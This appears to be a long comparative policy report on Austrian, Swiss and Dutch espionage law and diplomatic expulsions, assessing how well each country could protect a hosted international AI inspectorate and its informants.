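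The definition covers only one part of the offence, though. Under the present section 256, a person must also set up, run or support a secret intelligence service, so harming Austria's reputation is not enough by itself. If the bill keeps that requirement, critics of the government are fairly safe. In the FPÖ's *Das geplante Spionagegesetz ist ein Anschlag auf die Rede-, Äußerungs- und Pressefreiheit* (2026), the party's constitutional spokesman, Michael Schilchegger, says the bill redefines support for espionage so broadly that journalists and politicians could count as accomplices. This would be the most serious claim if it were right, but he doesn't quote the bill's wording to support it.

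He quotes the government's official explanations, with some cuts. They mention sabotage, disinformation campaigns and targeted influence on decision-makers as acts that section 256 could cover. Spreading false reports may be punishable when it is organised and intended to manipulate. The FPÖ sees this as a threat to opposition politics and recalls how officials used the word "disinformation" during the pandemic.

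The two conditions would exclude an ordinary mistake or a harsh opinion. But political parties are organised too, and manipulative intent is hard to prove or disprove. The official explanations would be much more reassuring if they clearly linked such campaigns to a foreign service. Judges can consult these explanations when they interpret the law, but only its text binds them.

Stefan's other main objection is to section 319a. By his account, it would punish anyone who runs a "secret intelligence service or another secret service" to the detriment of an EU body, but it lacks the words "for a foreign power". He concludes that the government is aiming at people who expose wrongdoing and that prosecutors could charge a private research network investigating corruption in the EU.

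The lack of any reference to a foreign power or an intergovernmental body doesn't prove that the reform threatens reporters. The current section 256 has no such reference either, and it has been part of the code for decades. Only section 319 names such a client. Both versions of section 256 require a secret intelligence service, and this requirement protects reporters because a newsroom collects information to publish it, while an intelligence service usually keeps its reports secret. Still, the code doesn't define such a service, and a group of researchers who use false names and share their findings privately would be less safe than a newspaper.

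Adding "for a foreign power" to section 319a would also leave an AI inspectorate less protected. A company might hire private investigators to learn what inspectors had found at a competitor's data centre, or when they planned to visit its own. The amended section wouldn't cover those investigators unless they were working for a government. An explicit exemption for journalism and for reporting wrongdoing would address Stefan's worry while still letting the law apply to commercial spies.

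Government politicians have answered mostly by stressing the threat. Meinl-Reisinger said that espionage endangers Austria's security and its reputation as a seat of the UN. Heute's *A bisserl absurd* ("A bit absurd", 2026) reports that Jörg Leichtfried, the state secretary responsible for the DSN, hit back at critics on the public broadcaster ORF on 12 November. A government would be unlikely to set out to prosecute newspapers through section 319a, but a criminal law outlasts the government that writes it, and a later minister could interpret "reputation" less leniently. The FPÖ's objection exaggerates what the bill is meant to do, but it is a reasonable argument for clearer wording.

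### Four cases under the old and the proposed law

Suppose an officer of a foreign civilian intelligence service, accredited at a permanent mission in Vienna, pays an IAEA employee to copy inspection files. The officer also hires a young man through a messaging app to photograph the IAEA's staff entrance. Months later, a journalist receives leaked IAEA files and publishes them. The proposed law would treat these four people differently if the final text matches the November descriptions.

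| Person | Law in force | Proposed law |
|---|---|---|
| Accredited officer | Section 256 only if a court accepts harm to Austria; immunity blocks a trial | Section 319a and the recruiting offence; immunity still blocks a trial |
| IAEA employee | Section 256 only if a court accepts harm to Austria | Section 319a and the offence of being recruited |
| Throwaway agent | Section 256 if prosecutors prove harm and intent | Offence of being recruited, probably still with proof of intent |
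| Journalist | Normally no offence | Probably no offence, with some risk if a foreign service supplied the files |

The reform would change least for the accredited officer, because diplomatic immunity prevents a trial during the posting under either law. If the officer belonged to a military service, section 319 would already apply, but immunity would still prevent a trial. The new offence would matter mainly if the officer later returned to Austria without diplomatic status and a court decided that immunity no longer covered the spying. It would also let the police open a case against everyone around the officer without first having to show harm to Austria.

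The employee's position changes most. Functional immunity doesn't cover selling files, but today the employee's lawyer can concede that the client sold them and still argue that this violated no vital interest of Austria. Under section 319a the prosecutor would only have to show harm to the IAEA, which is much easier when the files reveal what inspectors know. The Czechoslovak case suggests that this matters, since the officer went free while the local source had a conviction.

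The related offence of spying out state secrets is unlikely to cover the employee either. According to JUSLINE's *§ 254 StGB Ausspähung von Staatsgeheimnissen*, it carries six months to five years in prison and requires a danger of serious harm to Austria's defence or foreign relations. Also, an IAEA file isn't normally an Austrian state secret.

The throwaway agent is the hardest case to judge. Leichtfried gave the example of someone who photographs a facility, and said that such people often don't know why or for whom they are working. This ignorance makes them difficult to convict, because Austrian law punishes negligence only where a statute expressly provides for it. Someone who honestly believed that the pictures were for an estate agent should therefore not be convicted under either law.

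If an agent suspected that a foreign service was involved and took the money anyway, that conditional intent would probably satisfy the intent requirement. The judge's instructions from 1998 suggest that a single job can count as support for a service under the present law, but the prosecutor must still connect, for example, one photograph of a doorway to a vital interest of Austria. An offence of letting oneself be recruited would remove most of that difficulty. The person who sent the messages would be guilty of recruiting, but is likely to be in another country.

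The journalist's legal risk depends more on the source of the files than on their content. If an IAEA employee leaks them to expose a cover-up, neither the employee nor the journalist is supporting a secret service, and section 319a shouldn't apply. But if a foreign service stole the files and passed them on through an anonymous account, publishing them helps that service. Prosecutors could argue that a journalist who suspected this and published anyway acted with conditional intent. Section 256 already allows this argument, but only when the service works to Austria's detriment. Section 319a would extend it to services that harm the IAEA.

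Journalists already run a greater risk with Austrian state secrets, because section 254 covers people who want to make such a secret public as well as those who want to pass it to a foreign power. If the leaked IAEA files included a classified Austrian document, section 254 could be more dangerous to the journalist than section 319a.

The four cases all concern the organisation itself, but an AI inspectorate's visitors would be targets too. An intelligence officer who recruits a delegate from Brazil may learn the inspectorate's plans without access to its files. It is unclear whether this harms the organisation within the meaning of section 319a. The new definition of detriment in section 256 might cover it as harm to Austria's reputation, and Vindobona reports that the March draft was meant to cover spying on other EU countries in this way. Brazil isn't in the EU, so a prosecutor would have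 to argue separately that spying on its delegate harms Austria's reputation.

The inspectorate's legal form also affects whether section 319a would cover it. The SPÖ describes the section as covering EU bodies and international organisations based in Austria, such as the UN. An inspectorate created by treaty with its seat in Vienna would fit that description. A loose network of national AI institutes with a small secretariat in Vienna might not, nor might the Vienna branch of an inspectorate with its seat elsewhere.

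### Could the inspectorate's own reporting channel break the law?

An AI inspectorate would probably want a confidential channel for people who know of hidden data centres or undeclared training runs, some of which would belong to armed forces or their suppliers. Because section 319 names an "intergovernmental body" as a possible client of an illegal military intelligence service, it could in theory cover this channel. No ruling cited in the debate over the reform deals with such a case, so the following is an interpretation of the text.

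The argument for liability is easy to make. The inspectorate is an intergovernmental body that operates in Austria and secretly collects information about military technology. Section 319 doesn't require harm to Austria or make an exception for good purposes. It also covers support of any kind, which could include a single report from an engineer at a defence company.

The channel is probably lawful. An inspectorate that receives reports of treaty violations is doing the job its member states gave it, and it would be odd for Austria to host an organisation and treat its core work as a crime. A channel that anyone can find on the inspectorate's website is also hard to describe as an intelligence service, even if the names of its users are secret. But this defence weakens if the inspectorate acts more like an intelligence service, for example by asking an informant to stay in a job and copy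 particular documents.

The risk would fall mainly on informants, such as an engineer living in Vienna, because they would not have the immunity that the inspectorate's staff would normally have for their official work. According to the 1992 ruling, section 319 requires activity inside Austria, so it should not cover someone who reports from California and never visits. Moving the channel's servers abroad would help less, because the staff who read the reports would still be working in Vienna.

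The November bill could make the problem slightly worse. If an employee of an Austrian company reported an illegal training run to the inspectorate, the report might well damage Austria's reputation or prosperity. The new section 256 would count that as detriment, and the maximum penalty would be ten years instead of two. A prosecutor would still have to argue that the inspectorate's reporting channel is a secret intelligence service, which seems far-fetched, but the employee might not want to rely on that when deciding whether to report. A sentence in the law exempting reports to a hosted inspectorate would remove the doubt.

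## Swiss and Dutch law on spying against hosted organisations

The Netherlands already has an espionage offence that names international organisations among its possible victims, and Austria's bill would introduce one too. Switzerland's espionage offences are much older and don't mention international organisations. A Swiss prosecutor would have to show that a theft from an inspectorate in Geneva fell under laws that protect Switzerland, its residents, its businesses or another state.

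### The four Swiss offences

Article 272 of the Swiss Criminal Code covers political espionage. It applies to anyone who gathers political intelligence for a foreign state, party or other organisation "to the detriment of Switzerland or its citizens, inhabitants or organisations" (English text in droit-bilingue.ch, *Swiss Criminal Code of 21 December 1937*, 1937). Recruiting others for this work, or helping with it, is also a crime. The maximum sentence is normally three years in prison. In serious cases, the minimum is one year and the maximum is 20, the code's general limit.

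Swiss law protects more people than Austria's section 256. The Austrian jury that acquitted Milan J. had to consider whether a service that watched Czech émigrés harmed Austria. A Swiss prosecutor could instead argue that it harmed the émigrés, because they were inhabitants.

Article 273, on economic espionage, punishes anyone who obtains a manufacturing or trade secret for a foreign authority, organisation or company, or makes one available to them. The penalties are the same. The recipient need not be a state, so the article can apply to private investigators working for a foreign competitor. But Swiss courts look for a link between the secret and Switzerland, and storing a copy of a Californian company's list of chips in a Geneva safe might not be enough.

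The other two articles deal with military intelligence. Article 274 prohibits gathering it for a foreign state to Switzerland's detriment, and Article 301 prohibits gathering it on Swiss territory for one foreign state against another. Both also punish recruiters and helpers. According to droit-bilingue.ch, Article 274 carries the same three-year maximum and one-year minimum for serious cases, and Article 301 carries a three-year maximum.

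Article 301 could be useful to an inspectorate because it does not require harm to Switzerland. If an intelligence officer in Geneva bought another country's declaration of its military data centres, the victim would be that country. But as with Austria's section 319, a court would have to decide whether "military" describes the information or the service that collects it.

### Whether an organisation in Geneva is a protected victim

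None of the four articles names international organisations, so whether they cover spying against one depends mainly on the phrase "its citizens, inhabitants or organisations" in article 272. Inspectors and clerks who live in Geneva are inhabitants, whatever their nationality, so the article should cover spying that exposes their home addresses or endangers an informant there. A delegate who flies in for a week is probably not an inhabitant.

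It is less clear whether the organisation itself qualifies. "Its" suggests organisations that belong to Switzerland, such as a trade union or a foundation under Swiss law, and a body created by treaty belongs to no state. A prosecutor could reply that an organisation with its seat in Geneva is as much a part of Swiss life as a foreigner who lives there, and could also use the Austrian ministry's argument that spying on hosted organisations harms the host. Article 1 of the code allows punishment only for acts that the law expressly makes an offence, which favours the narrower reading.

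In 2018 the Swiss attorney general's office confirmed that it had been investigating two men since March 2017 on suspicion of political espionage, over a cyberattack on the World Anti-Doping Agency in Lausanne. The case is only a partial guide to how the law applies to treaty bodies, because the agency is a foundation under Swiss private law and so fits the phrase "its organisations" more easily than they would.

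Under article 66 of the law on the federal criminal authorities, the prosecution of political offences, which include espionage, also needs the Swiss government's authorisation. The government may refuse it to protect the country's interests. It could therefore block a strong case of spying on an inspectorate because Switzerland was about to host peace talks with the state responsible. A host agreement can't easily remove this power, but it could oblige the government to consult the inspectorate before refusing.

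### Two Swiss convictions that matter to informants

The best-known people convicted under article 273 thought of themselves as whistleblowers. Stanley Adams, a manager at the drug company Roche, told the European Commission in 1973 that Roche was breaking competition rules. The Commission later fined the company, but a Swiss court convicted Adams of economic espionage and gave him a suspended one-year sentence. The European Court of Justice ruled in 1985 that the Commission had to compensate him for half of the harm he suffered, partly because it had let Roche see documents that helped to identify him.

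Hervé Falciani, a computer specialist at HSBC's private bank in Geneva, copied client data that French authorities then used to pursue tax evaders. In 2015 Switzerland's Federal Criminal Court sentenced him in his absence to five years.

An engineer at a Swiss company who reported an undeclared training run to an AI inspectorate would be in much the same position as Adams. The engineer's lawyer could argue that an organisation with its seat in Geneva isn't "foreign", unlike the Commission in Brussels, but that would be a weak defence to rely on when deciding whether to send a document. If the inspectorate were based in Geneva, it would need an explicit exemption from article 273 for its informants even more than it would need a new offence against spies.

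### What the Dutch law covers

Dutch law had a different gap. It punished people who passed on state secrets, took bribes, hacked computers or broke a duty of confidentiality, but it didn't cover an intermediary who passed on sensitive, unclassified information, or someone who reported on fellow exiles, unless they also committed another crime. The justice minister explained this gap in the Eerste Kamer's *Nota naar aanleiding van het verslag* (2024), his written answers to the upper house.

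The new offence, article 98d of the Dutch Criminal Code, took effect on 15 May 2025 under a royal decree in Staatsblad (2025), the official gazette. The text in Staatsblad's *Wet van 21 maart 2025 tot wijziging van het Wetboek van Strafrecht* (2025) requires a prosecutor to prove the following:

- The suspect acted intentionally and in covert involvement with a foreign power.
- The suspect either carried out harmful acts for that power or gave it intelligence, an object or data, directly or through others.
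- The suspect knew that this endangered the security of the Dutch state, its allies or an international organisation, or else vital infrastructure, the integrity and exclusivity of advanced technologies, or someone's safety.

The maximum sentence is eight years, or twelve if the crime takes place in wartime or causes death or serious injury. Anyone who induces another person to commit the offence faces the same penalties. The law also raises by a third the maximum sentences for hacking, bribery and breach of confidentiality when the offender acts for a foreign power.

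A prosecutor who can show danger to the organisation's security doesn't also have to show danger to the Netherlands. The minister told the Eerste Kamer in the *Nota naar aanleiding van het tweede verslag* (2025) that a real, foreseeable possibility of harm is enough. But the article protects only the organisation's security, which is narrower than its interests. Selling the date of a surprise inspection probably endangers that security, while selling a draft budget probably doesn't.

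The reference to advanced technologies gives prosecutors another way to bring a case. If an employee of an AI inspectorate sold a laboratory's technical secrets, prosecutors could rely on the danger to the technology, without having to show that the sale made the inspectorate itself less secure.

The minister defined "international organisation" broadly for the Eerste Kamer, as cooperation between states that is founded in international law, with common aims and at least one organ to pursue them. The organisation need not have its seat in the Netherlands, although he expected prosecutions mainly when it did or when the Netherlands was a member. An inspectorate created by treaty would qualify, but a loose network of national AI institutes might not, as in Austria.

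"Foreign power" is narrower and means a state, friendly or hostile. A company counts only if it acts as a state's intermediary and the suspect knows this. Article 98d therefore wouldn't cover an AI company that spied on the inspectorate for its own benefit, which is a weakness for a body that inspects companies. The same limit helps informants, because telling an inspectorate about a hidden data centre isn't passing information to a state. They would still have to be careful with Dutch state secrets, since disclosing those is an offence whoever receives them.

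### Criticism of the Dutch law

The Council of State, which advises the Dutch government on bills, objected that the original word "acts" seemed to cover all human behaviour, including neutral behaviour. In response, the government required the acts to be harmful and the involvement covert. When senators in the Eerste Kamer asked what "harmful" excluded, the minister conceded that he could hardly imagine an act that endangered the protected interests without being harmful. The word is therefore mostly a signal to judges, and the requirement of covert involvement does more to protect ordinary contacts with foreign governments.

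Two legal researchers, R. Jansen and M. Kouwenberg, asked in the title of a 2022 article whether the offence would be more than symbolic. They also wanted a better explanation of how it fitted with the right to receive and share information. The minister addressed that right by citing the offence's requirements of covertness and intent, and rulings in which the European Court of Human Rights had accepted penalties for disclosing information below the level of a state secret.

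His reply on the law's practical value was weaker. When senators asked for past cases that had failed because the offence didn't exist, he said none could be identified, since investigators look only for evidence of existing crimes. He also expected few prosecutions, because suspects may have immunity or be abroad, and an intelligence service may prefer to keep watching a spy rather than hand the case to prosecutors. Still, he argued that the offence would let Dutch prosecutors seek evidence from other countries. He also argued that keeping Dutch law in line with that of other European countries would reduce the risk of spies finding the Netherlands an easier target than its neighbours. This second argument matters to an inspectorate only if spies pay attention to sentencing law, and those with immunity have little reason to.

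Senators also asked about a journalist who writes for a foreign news agency that a regime is rumoured to control. The minister wouldn't discuss the example but told the Eerste Kamer that journalism normally falls outside the article, because journalists don't intend to endanger the protected interests. The exception is someone who demonstrably uses journalism as cover for spying. This reassurance depends on how judges interpret intent, and the article has no explicit exemption for the press.

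The Dutch law should benefit members of diaspora communities, because the minister said it covers people who secretly report on them to a foreign government. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's consultation report, *Wetsvoorstel uitbreiding strafbaarstelling spionageactiviteiten*, lists advice from police, prosecutors, judges, lawyers, the intelligence services and businesses, but names no journalists' or diaspora organisation. Because of this advice, the ministry raised the maximum sentence from six years to eight.

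In the Dutch lower house's debate of April 2024 (Tweede Kamer, *Uitbreiding strafbaarheid spionageactiviteiten*, 2024), one member doubted that investigators and courts could work with the law's terms and asked for a review after a year. Under the final law, the minister must report on its effects within three years, by May 2028.

### Dutch cases since May 2025

The first known case of its kind involved three 17-year-olds in The Hague. According to DutchNews' *Three teenagers investigated for suspected spying for Russia* (2025), prosecutors suspected that one of them was in contact with a hacker group linked to the Russian government and had told the other two to map wifi networks in the city. A tip from the MIVD started the investigation, and police arrested two of the boys on 22 September 2025.

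One boy had allegedly walked past Europol, the EU's judicial agency Eurojust and the Canadian embassy that August with a device that detects networks and intercepts data. His father said that a pro-Russian hacker had recruited the boy on Telegram, according to DutchNews' *Two Dutch teens arrested for spying, possibly for Russia* (2025). Experts cited by The Moscow Times (2025) said the boys could face up to eight years under the new law, although Dutch juvenile law normally limits detention at that age to two. By mid-October all three were back home.

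In October 2026 prosecutors widened an assault investigation against Ahmed Nasser, an Egyptian in Dutch custody, to include suspected activities for a foreign power, according to The Hague Insider's *Tensions rise between The Hague and Cairo* (2026). Egypt had already put diplomatic pressure on the Netherlands over his arrest, and protesters had gathered outside the Dutch embassy in Cairo for days. A host state that prosecutes spies has to be ready for this kind of pressure and protest.

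DutchNews' *Espionage Archives* for March 2026 lists a Dutch court's acquittal of a former counter-terrorism official accused of spying for Morocco. The case isn't a test of article 98d, because the government sent parliament a report about the leaks in December 2024, five months before the article took effect.

### The four cases in Geneva and The Hague

Suppose again that an officer at a permanent mission pays an inspectorate employee to copy files and hires a young man online to photograph the staff entrance, and that a journalist later publishes leaked files.

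The officer commits a crime in The Hague by inducing the employee to pass on the files. In Geneva, the same act is a crime if one of the four articles covers the files or their owner. Immunity prevents a trial in both cities, as in Vienna.

The Dutch case against the employee is fairly simple. The prosecutor must show that the employee secretly gave data to a foreign state and knew of the danger to the inspectorate's security. In Geneva, the result could depend on which file the employee copied. Article 272 is the likely charge for a list of informants living in the city, article 273 for a Swiss chip designer's secrets, and article 301 for information on a third country's military computing capacity. If the file contained only the plan for visiting a civilian data centre in Brazil, the prosecutor would probably have to persuade a court that the inspectorate itself was a protected victim.

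The young man will argue that he didn't know whom he was working for. Dutch law accepts conditional intent, so it is enough that he knowingly accepted a considerable chance that a foreign state was involved and that his pictures would endanger the inspectorate. The minister told the Eerste Kamer that encrypted messages, code words and attempts to hide the conduct could help prove awareness. A recruit who sincerely believed he was helping independent hackers might still avoid conviction, because the hackers aren't a state. Switzerland's Article 272 is stricter because it also covers spying for "any other foreign organisation", but a prosecutor would still have to show that the victim was one the article protects.

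The journalist is safe in both countries if an employee leaked the files to expose wrongdoing and they contain no state or trade secrets. If they contain trade secrets, the journalist is at risk in Switzerland, where a prosecutor might argue that publishing them makes them available to foreign companies. In the Netherlands, the risk is greater if a foreign intelligence service supplied the files. The minister's examples of harmful acts include publishing confidential information, so a journalist who knowingly and secretly worked with that service could be liable. Receiving files from an anonymous account is much weaker evidence of knowing cooperation.

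Going by the wording of the law alone, The Hague offers an inspectorate the best protection today. Austria's bill would bring Vienna close to that level and might cover commercial spies better than Dutch law does. Protection in Geneva would still depend on a broad reading of article 272.

| Law | Victim protected | Harm required | Maximum prison term | Recruitment punished | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
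| Austria, section 256 | Austria | Detriment to Austria | 5 years | No separate offence | 1975; present penalty since December 2021 |
| Austria, section 319 | None named | None, but only military intelligence services | 2 years | No separate offence | 1975 |
| Austria, proposed section 319a | EU bodies and organisations based in Austria | Detriment to the organisation | 5 years | Yes, under separate new offences | Mid-February 2027 if parliament approves |
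| Switzerland, article 272 | Switzerland, its citizens, inhabitants and organisations | Detriment to any of these | 3 years; 20 in serious cases | Yes | 1942, with the code |
| Switzerland, article 273 | Holders of trade secrets linked to Switzerland | None beyond obtaining or passing on the secret | 3 years; 20 in serious cases | No separate offence | 1942, with the code |
| Switzerland, article 274 | Switzerland | Detriment to Switzerland | 3 years; 20 in serious cases | Yes | Present text since 1951 |
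| Switzerland, article 301 | Foreign states | Spying directed against another state | 3 years | Yes | 1942, with the code |
| Netherlands, article 98d | The state, allies, international organisations, infrastructure, advanced technologies, people | Danger to any of these | 8 years; 12 in wartime or after death or serious injury | Yes | 15 May 2025 |

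## Refusing and expelling officers who hold diplomatic status

Even a strict espionage law does little against an officer with diplomatic status, because immunity prevents a trial in Vienna, Geneva or The Hague. The host state can instead refuse a visa or accreditation, limit the size of the mission, ask the sending state to waive the officer's immunity, or declare the officer persona non grata.

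### Refusing a visa or accreditation

A Russian diplomat needs an Austrian visa before taking up a post in Vienna. If the intelligence services recognise the applicant as an intelligence officer, the foreign ministry can refuse the visa without making a public accusation, and Russia has to leave the post empty or propose someone else. The officer never gets immunity in Austria, and the DSN doesn't have to spend months following them.

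The ministry told the Rechnungshof Österreich that it refuses entry or accreditation in several dozen cases a year, based on intelligence. According to News.at, Foreign Minister Beate Meinl-Reisinger said in November 2026 that 63 visas had been refused since the present government took office in March 2025. This is about three a month. Trend.at's *Russland weist Österreichs Wirtschaftsdelegierte aus* (2026) reports a ministry figure of around 70 Russian diplomats "since the spring", but this includes refused accreditations. The two figures fit together well if the ministry meant the spring of 2025, but if it meant 2026, it was refusing people much faster than Meinl-Reisinger's count suggests.

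Three refusals a month is a lot for a country of Austria's size. Between February 2022 and May 2024, 80 new staff arrived at Russia's missions in Austria, which is also about three a month. If most of the 63 refusals concerned Russians and arrivals continued at that rate, Austria turned away nearly as many Russians as it admitted. Some of those refusals may have concerned the same post, though, because Russia can keep proposing officers until one is accepted.

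Refusals probably explain more of the fall in the number of Russian diplomats in Austria than expulsions do. The number fell from 142 in May 2024 to 117 in August 2026, and Austria expelled only four Russians in that time. The remaining drop of 21 must have come from refused replacements or from Russia's own decisions.

This tool works only if someone recognises the name. A young officer on a first posting may have no record with any Western service. The services also don't see every visa application, and the DSN receives data on diplomats already in Austria only when it asks.

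### Limiting a mission's size

A host that can't tell which diplomats are intelligence officers can reduce the total number of diplomats. In February 2023, the Netherlands told Russia that it could have no more diplomats in the Netherlands than the Dutch had in Russia, which meant about ten Russians had to leave. The Dutch foreign minister, Wopke Hoekstra, said that Russia kept trying to bring in intelligence officers under diplomatic cover.

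A host state can limit the size of a mission without evidence against any individual, and the limit stops the sending state from replacing everyone who leaves. But the sending state chooses who stays. It may send home a consular clerk and keep the officer who runs sources, so a smaller mission can end up with a higher share of spies.

The Vienna Convention's rule on mission size applies to embassies, so the host of an AI inspectorate would need a similar rule for permanent missions in the host agreement. The host would also need a way to decide how many delegates each member state requires. A country with hundreds of data centres could reasonably ask for more than a country with none.

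### Asking for a waiver of immunity

If prosecutors want to investigate an accredited officer, the host state can ask the sending state to waive immunity. Austria tried this in 2025, after a suspected espionage case at the oil and gas company OMV. According to Vienna.at, prosecutors began investigating an OMV employee in late August on suspicion of obtaining trade secrets for a foreign country. VOL.AT's *After Russian OMV Espionage* reports that investigators searched his home and found many internal documents. He also had insight into OMV's co-owner, the Abu Dhabi National Oil Company.

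The Russian embassy refused to waive its diplomat's immunity, which blocked the investigation against him. Austria then declared him persona non grata, according to Vindobona's *Russian Diplomat Expelled Following OMV Espionage Case* (2025). He left on 24 September, one day before the declaration took effect. The employee lost his job but stayed free because prosecutors did not seek an arrest warrant.

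Russia predictably refused Austria's request to waive the man's immunity, but the request gave Moscow a chance to withdraw him quietly. It also made the expulsion easier to justify, since Austria had first tried to use its courts. A request to waive the immunity of an inspectorate's own employee is much more likely to succeed, because the head of the organisation decides.

### How Austria decides on an expulsion

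When the DSN or the army's Abwehramt has information that could lead to an expulsion, its head takes it to the foreign ministry in person. The Rechnungshof found that the two heads pass on such information only orally and normally hand over no documents. The foreign ministry then examines the evidence with the services and the other ministries concerned. If they find enough signs of misconduct, the government decides after hearing from all of these ministries.

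Oral briefings protect sources because they leave no document to leak, and Austria has good reason to worry about leaks after the Egisto Ott case. But they also make decisions hard to review. If the foreign ministry declines to act, a later minister or auditor may have no written record to compare with what happened next.

Some refusals to expel may have reasons other than weak evidence. The ministries described their cooperation as good, but the DSN told the auditors that interests sometimes conflicted over expulsions. The auditors don't explain the conflicts. A security service might want an officer out while diplomats worry about their embassy in Moscow, or it might want to keep watching an officer whom politicians want to expel for publicity.

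### When the officer is accredited to an organisation

If a diplomat is accredited to an international organisation, Austria's foreign ministry must also consult the organisation before deciding, under the host agreement. It doesn't need the organisation's consent, so an organisation that objects can delay the decision and make it embarrassing but probably can't stop it.

The agreements differ in how much they restrict the host:

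- **Austria:** Under the IAEA's 1957 agreement, Austria must hold consultations before it makes a delegate leave, and it may not refuse one entry because of official work. Austria can answer that spying isn't official work, but a state whose delegate it turns away will say that the suspicion is a pretext.
- **Switzerland:** Its 1948 agreement with the World Health Organization reserves the government's right to take precautions for Swiss security. The government must contact the organisation as soon as circumstances allow, to agree on measures that protect the organisation's interests. This gives Switzerland more freedom than Austria, because it can act first in an emergency.
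- **Netherlands:** Many states' ambassadors to the Netherlands also represent them at the OPCW. The Dutch government can declare such a person persona non grata as an ambassador, but it would also be removing a delegate to the OPCW, whose other members may object.

Consultation also carries a security risk, because an inspectorate would employ people from many member states and one of them might warn the officer's government. The host would therefore want to speak only to the inspectorate's head and perhaps its chief of security. Since Austria's services normally put nothing in writing, the head might have to respond to a serious accusation without seeing any evidence.

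Austria may be more reluctant to expel delegates than embassy staff. News reports give the postings of 12 of the 14 Russians it has expelled since the start of 2023. Nine worked at the embassy. Two were at Russia's mission to the UN in Vienna, according to DW's *Austria expels four Russian diplomats* (2023), and one was at its mission to the OSCE. So a quarter of the 12 came from missions to international organisations, although 59% of Russia's diplomats in Austria worked at such missions in May 2024. Twelve cases are too few to prove reluctance, and Russia may put more of its intelligence officers in the embassy. But the difference is large enough for an inspectorate to ask about it.

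### Reconciling Austria's figures

The published totals of expulsions from Austria seem to contradict one another. The auditors counted 11 since Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, while the government counts eight since March 2025. The Straits Times' *Austria toughening espionage law to address Vienna’s ‘den of spies’ image* (2026) gives 18 since 2020. Adding up the individual cases resolves most of the difference.

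| Date | Russians expelled | Total since 2020 | Total since February 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| April 2022 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| February 2023 | 4 | 9 | 8 |
| March 2024 | 2 | 11 | 10 |
| September 2025 | 1 | 12 | 11 |
| April 2026, announced in May | 3 | 15 | 14 |
| October 2026 | 4 | 19 | 18 |

The last three rows make up the government's eight. The total of 18 is correct for the period since February 2022, but a count from 2020 should give 19, because The Moscow Times reported an expulsion for espionage in April 2020. Either the newspapers gave the wrong starting year, or their source left out the OMV diplomat, who left before his expulsion took effect.

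The auditors' figure has a similar problem. They finished their examination in May 2025, when the total since the invasion was ten. They may have added the September case before publishing, or used an older figure. JURIST's *Austria orders 2 Russia diplomats to leave the country by March 19* already gave 11 in March 2024, counting from 2020.

By either count, Austria has expelled few people. The auditors placed Austria's total among the lower ones in the EU and noted that Czechia expelled 18 Russians in 2021 alone. Hungary, which had also been close to Moscow for years, ordered out ten Russian diplomats at once in September 2026 (Connor, 2026, *Hungary orders 10 Russian diplomats to leave*). Four of Austria's 18 expulsions were part of a coordinated EU response to the killings of civilians in Bucha, so they are a weaker sign of Austria's willingness to act on its own evidence.

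All 11 people in the auditors' count were Russian, as were the seven expelled in 2026, even though the DSN has concerns about Iran's embassy in Vienna. This record doesn't show whether Austria would expel a Chinese or American officer for spying on an AI inspectorate.

### The antennas on Russian roofs

Austria expelled three Russian diplomats in spring 2026 over what its officials called an "antenna forest", the many satellite dishes Russia had put on its embassy in Vienna's third district and on a housing complex for diplomatic staff in Donaustadt. The DSN had warned for years that the dishes could intercept other states' satellite communications (Murphy 2026, *Austria expels three Russian diplomats over signals spying*).

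Interception of this kind is fairly simple in principle. A communications satellite sends its signal over a wide area, often much of a continent, and any suitable dish in that area can receive it. The listener doesn't need to enter a building or break into a network, and the people communicating have no way to notice. If they encrypt their messages well, the listener can't read them but may still learn when a link is busy and how much data it carries.

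ABC News' *Austria expels 4 Russian diplomats linked to espionage, official says* (2026) cites a report by the public broadcaster ORF that the installations let Russia intercept data that international organisations in Vienna sent over satellite internet. Vindobona's *A Blow to “Antennenwald”* reports that the journalist Erich Moechel studied high-resolution maps and concluded that the antennas were aligned with targets such as the UN, the OSCE and the IAEA. A satellite dish has to point at a satellite, not an office, so this alignment matters only if the satellites carried those organisations' traffic. When asked why the installations were a particular threat, the DSN's head, Sylvia Mayer, said only that it had to do with their size and nature.

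Within a few weeks, Austria took several measures against three Russian embassy employees suspected of spying. In April it summoned the Russian ambassador, according to The Moscow Times' *Austria Expels 3 Russian Diplomats on Suspicion of Spying* (2026). It also asked Russia to lift their immunity, but Russia did not comply, according to European Pravda's *Austria expelled three Russian diplomats personae non gratae over espionage* (2026). Vindobona's *Austria Expels Three Suspected Russian Spies Disguised as Diplomats* reports that the foreign ministry declared the three personae non gratae in mid-April. The ministry confirmed this publicly on 4 May, after ORF had first reported the story and the three had left.

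Expelling three people wouldn't have stopped the interception by itself, because others could operate the same equipment. The pressure on Russia to remove the dishes was probably more useful. By November Russia had taken down three installations, according to Meinl-Reisinger, who called that a thinning of the forest, so some antennas evidently remain. An inspectorate in Vienna would have to assume that somebody was recording its communications and encrypt everything before it left the office.

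### The Swiss and Dutch records

The Netherlands has expelled far more people than Austria. In March 2018 it expelled two Russians after the poisoning of the former spy Sergei Skripal in England, and in April it expelled four Russian military intelligence officers caught near the OPCW. In June 2018 it expelled two employees of the Iranian embassy. In March 2022 it expelled 17 Russian intelligence officers in a single day, almost as many as Austria has expelled since Russia invaded Ukraine.

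A smaller Dutch case is more relevant to an AI inspectorate. In December 2020 the government expelled two SVR officers posing as diplomats at the Russian embassy. They had built a network of sources in Dutch high-tech companies and were interested in artificial intelligence, semiconductors and nanotechnology. An inspectorate would collect much the same information from the companies it inspects.

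Switzerland did not join the coordinated expulsions of 2018 or 2022. Austria joined only in 2022. Switzerland may have refused accreditation or asked people to leave without announcing it, so its public record could understate how often it acts. But a quiet removal does little to deter other officers, who may never hear of it.

The Swiss parliament has demanded that the government expel foreign spies consistently. Expulsion would then be the normal response, whereas the government has preferred to weigh each case. The government would also find it harder to let an officer stay for the sake of hosting peace talks with the officer's government. But someone would still have to decide whether there is enough proof of spying, and a government that wants to avoid a quarrel could always judge the evidence insufficient.

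### What expulsions cost and what they achieve

Russia usually retaliates. After Austria expelled four Russians in February 2023, Russia expelled four Austrians, according to The Kyiv Independent. They were reportedly the head of the Austrian Cultural Forum in Moscow, a trade representative and two administrative employees, according to Vindobona's *Who Were the Four Expelled Austrian Diplomats in Moscow?* (2023). After the OMV case, Russia announced that it would expel one Austrian of comparable rank. After the October 2026 expulsions, its deputy foreign minister promised a proportionate response that would be "inevitably painful" for Vienna, according to News.at's *Russland droht Wien mit Vergeltung wegen Ausweisungen* (2026).

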